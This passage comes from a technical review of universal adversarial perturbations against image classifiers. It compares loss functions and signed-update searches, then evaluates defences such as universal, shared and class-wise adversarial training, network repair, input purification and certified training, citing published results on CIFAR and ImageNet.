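| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

This weighting helps a targeted search, because an input's weight shrinks as the input reaches t, but it hurts an untargeted search, because inputs that have not yet been fooled can have almost no weight.

### Where to put the cap

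A cap on the loss sets an input's gradient to zero once its loss exceeds a threshold. Shafahi and colleagues use β = 9, which corresponds to p_y ≈ 0.0001. Mummadi and colleagues use κ = −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61, which corresponds to p_y = 0.2. This second probability is approximate for their loss because they also smooth the labels, assigning a little of the target probability to other classes.

These two caps can favour different patterns. Suppose that a search compares three patterns on ten inputs:

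- Pattern A gives one input a loss of 30 and the other nine a loss of 0.1.
- Pattern B gives three inputs a loss of 8 and the other seven a loss of 0.1.
- Pattern C gives all ten inputs a loss of 2, and some rival class has a higher probability than y on each.

| Pattern | Inputs fooled | Mean loss, no cap | Mean loss, β = 9 | Mean loss, κ = 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | **3.09** | 0.99 | 0.25 |
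| B | 3 | 2.47 | **2.47** | 0.55 |
| C | 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **1.61** |

Without a cap, the best pattern by mean loss fools one input. The cap of 9 rules out such extreme cases, but three very confident mistakes still score higher than ten moderate ones. The pattern that fools every input ranks first only under the lower cap.

A low cap can also stop too early. If a ten-class network gives y a probability of 0.19 and every rival 0.09, the loss is already above κ although the label is still correct. With K classes, a loss above log K guarantees a mistake, because p_y is then below 1/K and another class must be above it. That threshold is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for ImageNet, so the cap of 9 drops only misclassified inputs on both. But when a network is confident, y usually has one main rival, and κ then drops an input when the rival leads by 1.4 units of raw score. The cap of 9 keeps the input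 until the lead is about 9 units. The extra lead may help the pattern work on new images, but it uses part of a limited budget on inputs that are already misclassified.

Signed steps make a cap easier to use. As more inputs pass the cap, the mean gradient shrinks, and plain gradient steps shrink with it. A signed step keeps its size, and its direction is set by the inputs still below the cap. But with fewer inputs contributing, the signs are noisier. If 90% of inputs are above the cap, a batch of 16 has 1.6 contributing inputs on average, and 19% of batches leave the pattern unchanged because they have none.

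Shafahi and colleagues tested their cap on Inception-V3, using signed steps and five random subsets of training images. The attack reduced accuracy on the ImageNet validation set more with β = 9 than with no cap. The experiment supports capping for that network but doesn't show whether a cap as low as κ would do better. Mummadi and colleagues justify their cap by the "winner-takes-all" tendency of an unlimited loss, but they give no comparison.

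*CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) provides further evidence from a search for a pattern that fools a network on chosen classes while leaving the others alone. For the chosen classes, it compared cross-entropy with a bounded loss, max(z_c − z_r, 0), where c is the class predicted for the clean image and r its strongest rival. This loss becomes zero once the image's predicted label changes, so the image stops contributing to the search. On a CIFAR-10 network with five chosen classes, cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 84.4 percentage points on those classes and by 48.5 on the others. With the bounded loss, the drops were 81.9 and 10.2 points. Ignoring images once they are fooled evidently makes it much easier to find a pattern that spares the other classes.

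### Why targeted searches leave the cap out

The same cap would undermine a targeted search, because the inputs with the highest loss are those to which the network gives t the lowest probability. If the network gives t a probability of one in a million for a photograph, the loss is 13.8. A cap of 9 would remove that photograph from the search, and a cap of κ would remove every input with p_t below 0.2. At the start of the search, that may be nearly every input, so the pattern would hardly change. Mummadi and colleagues therefore used no cap in their targeted attack on street scenes.

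Even without a cap, the fading weight limits how far cross-entropy pushes an input that has reached t. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows mathematically and experimentally that attacks using cross-entropy can raise the raw scores only up to a certain limit, which attacks on the raw scores themselves can exceed. This limit doesn't affect the success rate on the search images, because an input counts as a success as soon as t leads. It could matter for new images or other networks, where t's lead may shrink.

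### Limiting the gradient

Clipping the mean gradient's norm, or its entries to [−c, c], does not change a signed step because the signs stay the same. Clipping matters only when the search adds gradients from several batches before taking the sign, as it does with momentum or SGA, because it then reduces the influence of batches with large gradients.

Limiting each input's gradient before averaging, by contrast, changes how much the inputs count relative to each other. In the earlier example, the first entries of the three gradients were 0.9, −0.1 and −0.2, with a positive mean. Truncating each entry at 0.2 gives 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, whose mean is negative, so the step in that coordinate reverses. As the limit c approaches zero, every non-zero entry becomes c or −c, and the sign of the mean becomes a majority vote among the signs of those entries.

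Limiting each gradient's ℓ2 norm is gentler. The three gradients have norms of 0.93, 0.37 and 0.37. Scaling the largest gradient down to a norm of 0.37 leaves the three gradients with first entries of 0.36, −0.1 and −0.2, and the mean of these entries stays positive.

A loss cap is an abrupt version of such a limit, since it removes an input's gradient entirely once the network misclassifies the input badly enough. A gradient limit depends only on the gradient's size, so it can also shrink a large gradient from an input the network still classifies correctly, which may slow the search where progress is possible.

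Scaling can also act inside the loss. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) reports that a scaled cross-entropy beat the ordinary one most of the time on CIFAR-10. Dividing the raw scores by a constant before the softmax would change the inputs' relative weights. For example, if class y leads a single rival by 10 units, the input's weight is about 0.00005, and halving the scores raises it to 0.007. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant would have no effect in a signed search.

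### Which loss works best without a target?

Margin losses avoid the problem of tiny weights by using the raw scores directly. They lower z_y − z_r, the lead of y over its strongest rival r, and many versions stop once the rival leads by a set margin m. With a single serious rival, the weights are:

| Loss | Confidently correct input | Input at the boundary | Confidently wrong input |
|---|---|---|---|
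| Cross-entropy | near 0 | 0.5 | near 1 |
| Capped cross-entropy | near 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin, stopping at m | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Experimental results contradict the prediction, based on this reasoning, that a margin loss that stops should suit an untargeted search best. When *CD-UAP* attacked all classes at once, the bounded loss reached fooling ratios of 94.2% on VGG-19, 90.2% on ResNet-152 and 85.9% on Inception-V3, compared with 93.5%, 86.8% and 83.1% for uncapped cross-entropy.

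Weng and colleagues found the opposite order in a larger comparison. They made each pattern from 20,000 ImageNet images in five passes, with Adam and a budget of 10. The table gives the mean fooling ratio on three attacked networks. It also gives the mean on four other networks for patterns made on ResNet-50.

| Loss | Attacked network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between clean and perturbed scores | 96.1% | 71.3% |
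| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 59.9% |
| Cross-entropy on the difference between perturbed and clean scores | 94.2% | 61.5% |
| Size of the activations in hidden layers | 90.0% | 35.1% |
| Margin, stopping at m | 88.3% | 57.0% |
| Cross-entropy towards each image's least likely class | 87.9% | 57.3% |

Uncapped cross-entropy did well here, so a cap is not essential for a high fooling ratio. The poor result for the margin loss may come from its settings. With a loss of the same form, Zhang and colleagues had reached 94.3% on VGG-16 and 95.0% on VGG-19, while Weng and colleagues got 88.8% and 88.7%. These two implementations differ by about as much as the two losses do. The value of m is one possible cause, because a small margin lets unseen images fall back across the boundary.

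Weng and colleagues attribute the weak result for the least likely class to its distant decision boundary. Conflict between images probably also contributes, since each image has its own target and one shared perturbation can't push images towards hundreds of classes at once.

The cosine loss has a built-in lower limit of −1. If θ is the angle between the clean and perturbed score vectors, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed vector has length sin θ divided by that vector's length. An input therefore contributes most when the vectors are at right angles and little once they point in nearly opposite directions. The gradient is also exactly zero at δ = 0, where the two vectors coincide, so a search with this loss should start from a small random pattern.

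When Huang and colleagues changed only the loss in a common search program, the ranking of the cosine and margin losses reversed. The margin loss changed an average of 90.1% of labels over four CIFAR-10 networks and 98.5% over four CIFAR-100 networks, against 86.4% and 97.1% for the cosine loss. These tests left little room for improvement. A pattern that sends every image to one class changes at most about 90% of labels with ten equally common classes and 99% with a hundred, and the margin loss was already close to those limits.

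Only Liu and colleagues made such a comparison with an update that definitely takes the sign. They ran SPGD and SGA with cross-entropy capped at 9 and with a loss on the raw scores. Averaging their results over five networks gives:

| Search | Loss | Attacked network | Other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | Raw scores | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| SPGD | Capped cross-entropy | 92.8% | 56.1% |
| SGA | Raw scores | 93.5% | 61.8% |
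| SGA | Capped cross-entropy | 95.3% | 62.0% |

With the plain signed update, capped cross-entropy and raw scores perform about equally on the attacked network, and raw scores transfer slightly better to other networks. Capped cross-entropy gains more from SGA. These runs don't include uncapped cross-entropy, so they don't isolate the effect of the cap.

### Which loss works best with a target?

In targeted searches, cross-entropy and a stopping margin loss both give nearly full weight to inputs far from the target class t and little or none to inputs well inside it. Their results were correspondingly close in the comparison by Weng and colleagues, where the margin loss put 78.1% of images in the target class and cross-entropy put 76.6%, averaged over eight targets and three networks.

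That comparison also includes a targeted "relative" cross-entropy, which gives a rough idea of the noise. As printed, it adds a term to ordinary cross-entropy that depends only on the clean image. This term doesn't change the gradient with respect to δ, so the search should behave the same with either loss. Their averages differ by less than 0.1 points, and the largest difference on a single network is 0.5. The margin loss's lead of 1.5 points is therefore probably real, though it comes entirely from ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Its advantage is clearer when patterns are tested on networks they weren't made on. Patterns made on ResNet-50 with the margin loss reached the target on 11.8% of images on other networks, compared with 8.6% for cross-entropy.

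If a raw-score loss has no stopping point, the weight on each input doesn't fade, so inputs that have already reached t contribute as much to the gradient as the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of adding a stopping point, with sea lion as the target and five runs per setting.

| Loss | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's score, no stop | 47.1% | 56.9% | 79.0% | 73.1% | 69.1% |
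| Target's score, stopping at a set lead | 49.4% | 58.4% | 82.8% | 72.3% | 70.6% |
| Lead over the strongest rival, stopping at a set lead | 57.6% | 57.9% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 71.4% |

The first two losses differ only in the stop, which raised success by 1.5 to 3.8 points on four of the five networks. On VGG-19 it lowered success by 0.8 points, well within the variation between runs. Unlike a cap on cross-entropy, this stop removes the inputs on which the pattern already succeeds and keeps those furthest from the target.

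## Can the same update train classifiers to resist universal perturbations?

Adversarial training defends a network by training it on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. When the sign-of-mean update generates the perturbations, the resulting CIFAR-10 classifiers lose only a few points of accuracy to new universal perturbations of the size used in training. Results on ImageNet are more mixed, and most of the protection disappears when the attacker can tailor the perturbation to each image.

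### One pattern that changes along with the network

Shafahi and colleagues call their method universal adversarial training. It looks for the weights w whose worst universal pattern does the least damage:

minimise over w the maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

A full search for δ after every change to the weights would be far too slow. The method instead keeps a single δ throughout training and makes two updates on each batch:

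1. Add the current δ to the images and move w one step that lowers their mean loss.
2. Compute the mean gradient ḡ with respect to δ at the new weights, and set δ ← clip(δ + ε·sign(ḡ), −ε, ε).

In step 1, the network trains against a pattern made from earlier batches, so the pattern has to work on images that weren't used to make it.

Each step has the full size ε, so two consecutive batches with the same gradient sign move any entry of δ to the limit on that side. Steps this coarse would work poorly for an attacker, but in training they let the perturbation reverse quickly when the classifier's weights change.

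The second gradient doubles the training time. A faster version computes the gradients for the weights and the input in one backward pass and updates w and δ at the same time, so training takes about as long as it would without a defence. It differs only in computing the gradient for δ with the weights from before their update instead of after it.

### Accuracy under attack

For CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained WideResNets for 80,000 steps with batches of 128 and a budget of 8. They then searched for new universal perturbations against the trained networks. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that perturbs each image separately.

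| Training | Clean accuracy | Universal attack | Per-image PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-image PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, δ updated with Adam | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Universal, δ updated with the sign | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, sign, single backward pass | 93.5% | 86.1% | not given |

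Universal training with the sign gives the highest accuracy under universal attack. The PGD-trained network scores lower only because its clean accuracy is lower, since the attack reduces its accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 for the universally trained network. The main advantages of universal training are therefore that it does less harm to clean accuracy and needs about a quarter of the computation of per-image PGD training.

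Per-image FGSM training takes about as much computation as universal training but works much worse. The FGSM-trained network classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly, more than its 91.4% on clean images, but misclassified every image perturbed by PGD. It may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation, which FGSM computes using the label. It couldn't do this with a universal perturbation, which is the same for all classes.

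For ImageNet, the budget was 10. AlexNet, a small network from 2012, gave these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, single backward pass | 48.4% | 28.3% |

Universal training lowered AlexNet's clean accuracy by 6.9 points, and the attack then removed another 7.5. A version that needs less computation lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points, and the attack removed another 20.1. ResNet-101, a larger network, did much better, keeping 74.4% accuracy under universal attack after universal training, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training.

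Universal training can also help an attacker. Per-image perturbations made on the universally trained CIFAR-10 network transferred well to other networks, and lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 22.0%. Perturbations made on the PGD-trained network lowered it only to 77.4%.

### Why the sign made a stronger opponent

Training against a weak attack adds little robustness, and if δ stayed at zero, the method would just be ordinary training. To measure the attack's strength during training, Shafahi and colleagues plotted the network's accuracy just before and just after each update of δ. The gap between the two curves, which shows how much one update hurts the network, was largest with the sign step, smaller with Adam, and invisible with the raw gradient (SGD). The network trained with raw-gradient updates was indeed relatively vulnerable to universal perturbations.

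As with the attacks, step length probably explains much of this, since a sign step can change a pixel value by 8 levels. The network trained with Adam, which also ignores the gradient's overall scale, was as accurate under universal attack as the sign-trained one, within sampling error. So the sign isn't essential against universal patterns. It may have a further benefit, though, because the sign-trained network resisted per-image PGD much better.

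### A new pattern for each group of images

Mummadi and colleagues train against new perturbations in every batch. Their method, shared adversarial training, splits a batch of d images into groups of s, called heaps. For each heap, they use the signed update to search for one pattern that raises the mean capped loss of its s images. They then train the network on both the perturbed and the clean images, weighting the perturbed loss by σ and the clean loss by 1 − σ.

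The search takes four steps of 0.5ε on CIFAR-10 or five steps of 0.4ε on larger images. Both add up to 2ε, just enough to move the perturbation at any pixel from −ε to ε.

Setting s = 1 gives ordinary per-image adversarial training, and larger heaps bring the attack closer to a universal one. If ρ(s) is the expected loss when every heap of size s gets its own worst pattern, then

adversarial risk = ρ(1) ≥ ρ(2) ≥ ρ(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ(d) ≥ universal risk.

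Each heap of 2s images can be built from two heaps of s images. The larger heap's best pattern could be applied to both smaller heaps, so finding a separate pattern for each cannot lower the loss. The last inequality holds for the same reason, since the best universal pattern could be applied to every batch.

For example, suppose four inputs have one feature each, the budget is 1, and a perturbation δ changes their losses by 3δ, −δ, −2δ and δ. Giving each input its own perturbation can raise the mean loss by up to 1.75. Using one perturbation for the first two inputs and another for the last two can raise it by up to 0.75, and using a single perturbation for all four can raise it by up to 0.25.

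Training on larger heaps therefore minimises a tighter upper bound on the universal risk. The bound depends on the search finding nearly the worst pattern for each heap, which four or five large steps may not do. Computing heap patterns takes no longer than computing per-image ones. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds with either method, compared with 3,118 and 3,840 seconds for two earlier defences that build universal patterns with DeepFool.

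### What shared training gains

Mummadi and colleagues tested the trained networks with their annealed search, so each figure in the last column is again an upper bound. The table shows some of these networks, and its ImageNet results are for the 200-class subset.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Change needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, heaps of 64 | 93.4% | 22.7 |
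| CIFAR-10 | Shared, heaps of 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Per-image | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | Shared, heaps of 32 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| ImageNet | Shared, heaps of 32 | 75.2% | 19.7 |
| ImageNet | Per-image | 74.8% | 20.2 |
| ImageNet | Shared, heaps of 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |
| ImageNet | Per-image | 71.8% | 23.9 |

Shared training raised robustness by about half on CIFAR-10 and by more than three quarters on ImageNet, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Accepting a loss of 3 to 5 points of accuracy tripled robustness. The advantage over per-image training is smaller. Shared training is more robust by 6 pixel levels at about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and has no advantage at about 75% accuracy on ImageNet.

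Small differences in this measure mean little, because the search sometimes fails. Three CIFAR-10 networks differed only in their per-image training budgets of 18, 22 and 26, and the changes needed for 75% errors were 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8 respectively. The network with a budget of 22 is unlikely to be so much more robust than the other two, so a better search would probably have lowered its figure.

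The advantage was much larger on Cityscapes, the street scenes. Both defences lowered the segmentation score on clean images from 49.3% to about 45%. (The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.)

| Training | Targeted universal | Untargeted universal | Targeted, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.92 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Per-image | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared, heaps of 5 | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

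Making the network with shared training predict the target scene took a maximum pixel change of 111.7, or 44% of the full pixel range. A pattern that strong is plainly visible and shows parts of the target scene. The comparison with per-image training is reasonable, even though shared training used a budget of 30 and per-image training only 8, because the two networks performed equally well on clean images. However, it covers only one network per method and 16 test images.

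The order reverses in the last column. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that training on shared perturbations mostly teaches the network to ignore structure added to an image, so it remains vulnerable to per-image perturbations that weaken real edges.

### Can one pattern keep up with the weights?

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a single δ, updated once per batch, could adapt quickly enough to the changing weights. Earlier defences had trained on fixed collections of universal patterns and gained little robustness, probably because the networks learned to resist only those patterns. If δ adapted much too slowly, universal training would fail in the same way, and the finished network would resist only the older patterns.

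On CIFAR-10, this mostly did not happen. The universally trained network was 91.8% accurate under the new signed search and 93.3% accurate under the DeepFool-based search, which works quite differently. The second result is weaker evidence of resistance, because the DeepFool-based search was also the weaker attack on undefended networks.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues tested the method more independently in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021). They trained networks with their own implementation and attacked them with new patterns. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.8% on a WideResNet and from 93.7% to 88.5% on a ResNet-18. These losses of about 5 points are larger than the 1.7-point loss in the original experiment, but accuracy fell to about 20% on the undefended versions of both networks.

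The version that uses less computation offers the best evidence that lag matters at all. Its gradient for δ is out of date by one weight update, and its accuracy under attack was 5.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 points lower with AlexNet. That weight update trains the network to resist the current δ on the current batch, so a gradient computed afterwards can point to a weakness that remains. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

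None of these experiments directly compares universal training with shared training. One paper reports accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, the other reports the perturbation size needed to reach a fixed error rate, and they use different networks.

### One pattern per class

Benz and colleagues found another weakness of using a single δ by looking at each class separately. When they attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell for every class except birds. The perturbation was probably pushing other images towards "bird", which does no harm to pictures of birds. Training against one perturbation at a time therefore exposes the network to stronger attacks on some classes than on others.

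One defense keeps a separate perturbation for each class during training and adds it only to images of that class. An attacker couldn't use these perturbations without knowing the true labels, so the tests used a single new perturbation for all images.

| Data and network | Universal training: clean, attacked | Class-wise training: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.4%, 89.8% | 94.9%, 94.8% |
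| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7%, 88.5% | 93.6%, 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 76.0%, 71.8% | 77.1%, 74.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, WideResNet | 89.0%, 81.3% | 91.0%, 90.4% |

Class-wise patterns nearly eliminate the loss under attack with ten classes, but help less with a hundred. A batch of 128 would hold about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10 but one or two on CIFAR-100, so each pattern's gradient would be much noisier on CIFAR-100. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, most patterns would go several batches without an update, and lag could become a problem.

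*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later method that also builds perturbations for particular categories. The method updates the weights and the perturbations in two parallel processes to make training more efficient.

### Repairing a finished network

Some newer defences start from a network that someone else has trained. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found that targeted universal patterns make a few units dominate a network's deep layers. To measure this, they apply a softmax to a layer's activations and compute the entropy, which is low when a few units dominate. Their method changes clean images slightly to lower this entropy, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. It needs no universal patterns, uses at most 5% of the training data, and took 19 minutes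 on average.

Across seven networks, the repair reduced the mean targeted success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. But the patterns used in this test were generated against the networks before the repair. Sun and colleagues then repeated the search against six of the repaired networks, with the same settings and target classes.

| Network and data | Old pattern, before repair | Old pattern, after repair | New pattern, after repair |
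|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |

The mean success rate was 2.6% with the old patterns and 23.6% with the new ones. The repair still removes most of the attack's success, but Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they call the repaired networks robust to adaptive attacks, because two of the networks classified more than a third of images as the attacker's class.

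The signed batch search was weaker than the main attack on the unrepaired ImageNet ResNet-50 (59.4% success versus 71.4%) but stronger on the repaired network (16.5% versus 11.5%). An evaluator who used only the attack that worked best before the repair would have underestimated how vulnerable the repaired network was.

Another test in the paper adds an entropy term to the attacker's loss, and success on the repaired ResNet-50 stayed at or below 0.1%. However, when the entropy term has zero weight, the attack is the same as the ordinary one, which reached 11.5% when run against the repaired network. The patterns in this test were therefore almost certainly computed on the original network, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who knows about the repair.

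The method is also weaker against untargeted patterns. Patterns made before the repair still changed 30.0% of labels on average after it, and 55.9% on VGG-19.

In the same paper, networks trained with TRADES, a per-image adversarial training method, were 81.6% accurate under the old targeted patterns, compared with 69.3% for the repaired networks. However, TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* raises the same concern about adversarial training for encoders, the networks that turn inputs into features for other models.

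According to the same 2026 paper, an attack on a shared encoder can affect any model built on it.

### Cleaning the input instead

A defender can also try to remove the pattern from each image without changing the network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three such filters on ImageNet networks: JPEG compression, NRP (a network trained to remove perturbations) and DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. The table gives mean fooling ratios over five networks.

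| Filter | SPGD | SGA | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 67.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| NRP | 49.4% | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| DiffPure | 37.8% | 37.8% | 39.7% |

JPEG compression offers little protection, and the stronger searches keep most of their advantage against it. With the other two filters, all three attacks do about equally well. Some of the remaining label changes may come from the filters themselves, since heavy cleaning can change a label without any attack. The search also ignored the filters, and Shafahi and colleagues note that attackers who know about a cleaning network can easily bypass it, at least with per-image perturbations.

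### How much protection can anyone prove?

All the accuracies above depend on the perturbations a search found, and a better search could lower them. SGA and DM-UAP both beat the plain signed search on undefended networks, but nobody appears to have published a test of either method directly against networks with universal or shared adversarial training.

Certification avoids this problem by proving a minimum accuracy that holds under every allowed perturbation. Xu and Singh (2024) designed a training method for this purpose, CITRUS, in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*. It computes a perturbation for each image in a batch and adds it to the other images. It then bounds the network's output over a small box around each result and trains the network to score the correct class highest throughout the box.

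Their verifier takes five images at a time and proves how many of them stay correct under any single shared pattern. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the averages were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Proven accuracy under a shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image PGD | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

The figures could be near zero even if no single pattern defeats these networks, because the verifier can fail to prove something true, and a pattern chosen for five images can do more harm than one that has to work on all of them, as the chain of bounds for heaps implies. But the figures leave a very wide range of possible accuracies under the worst pattern. For universal training, the searches found no pattern that lowered accuracy below about 90% on CIFAR-10 WideResNets, while the proof rules out almost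 none of the accuracies below that. CITRUS narrows the range by giving up about 31 points of clean accuracy.
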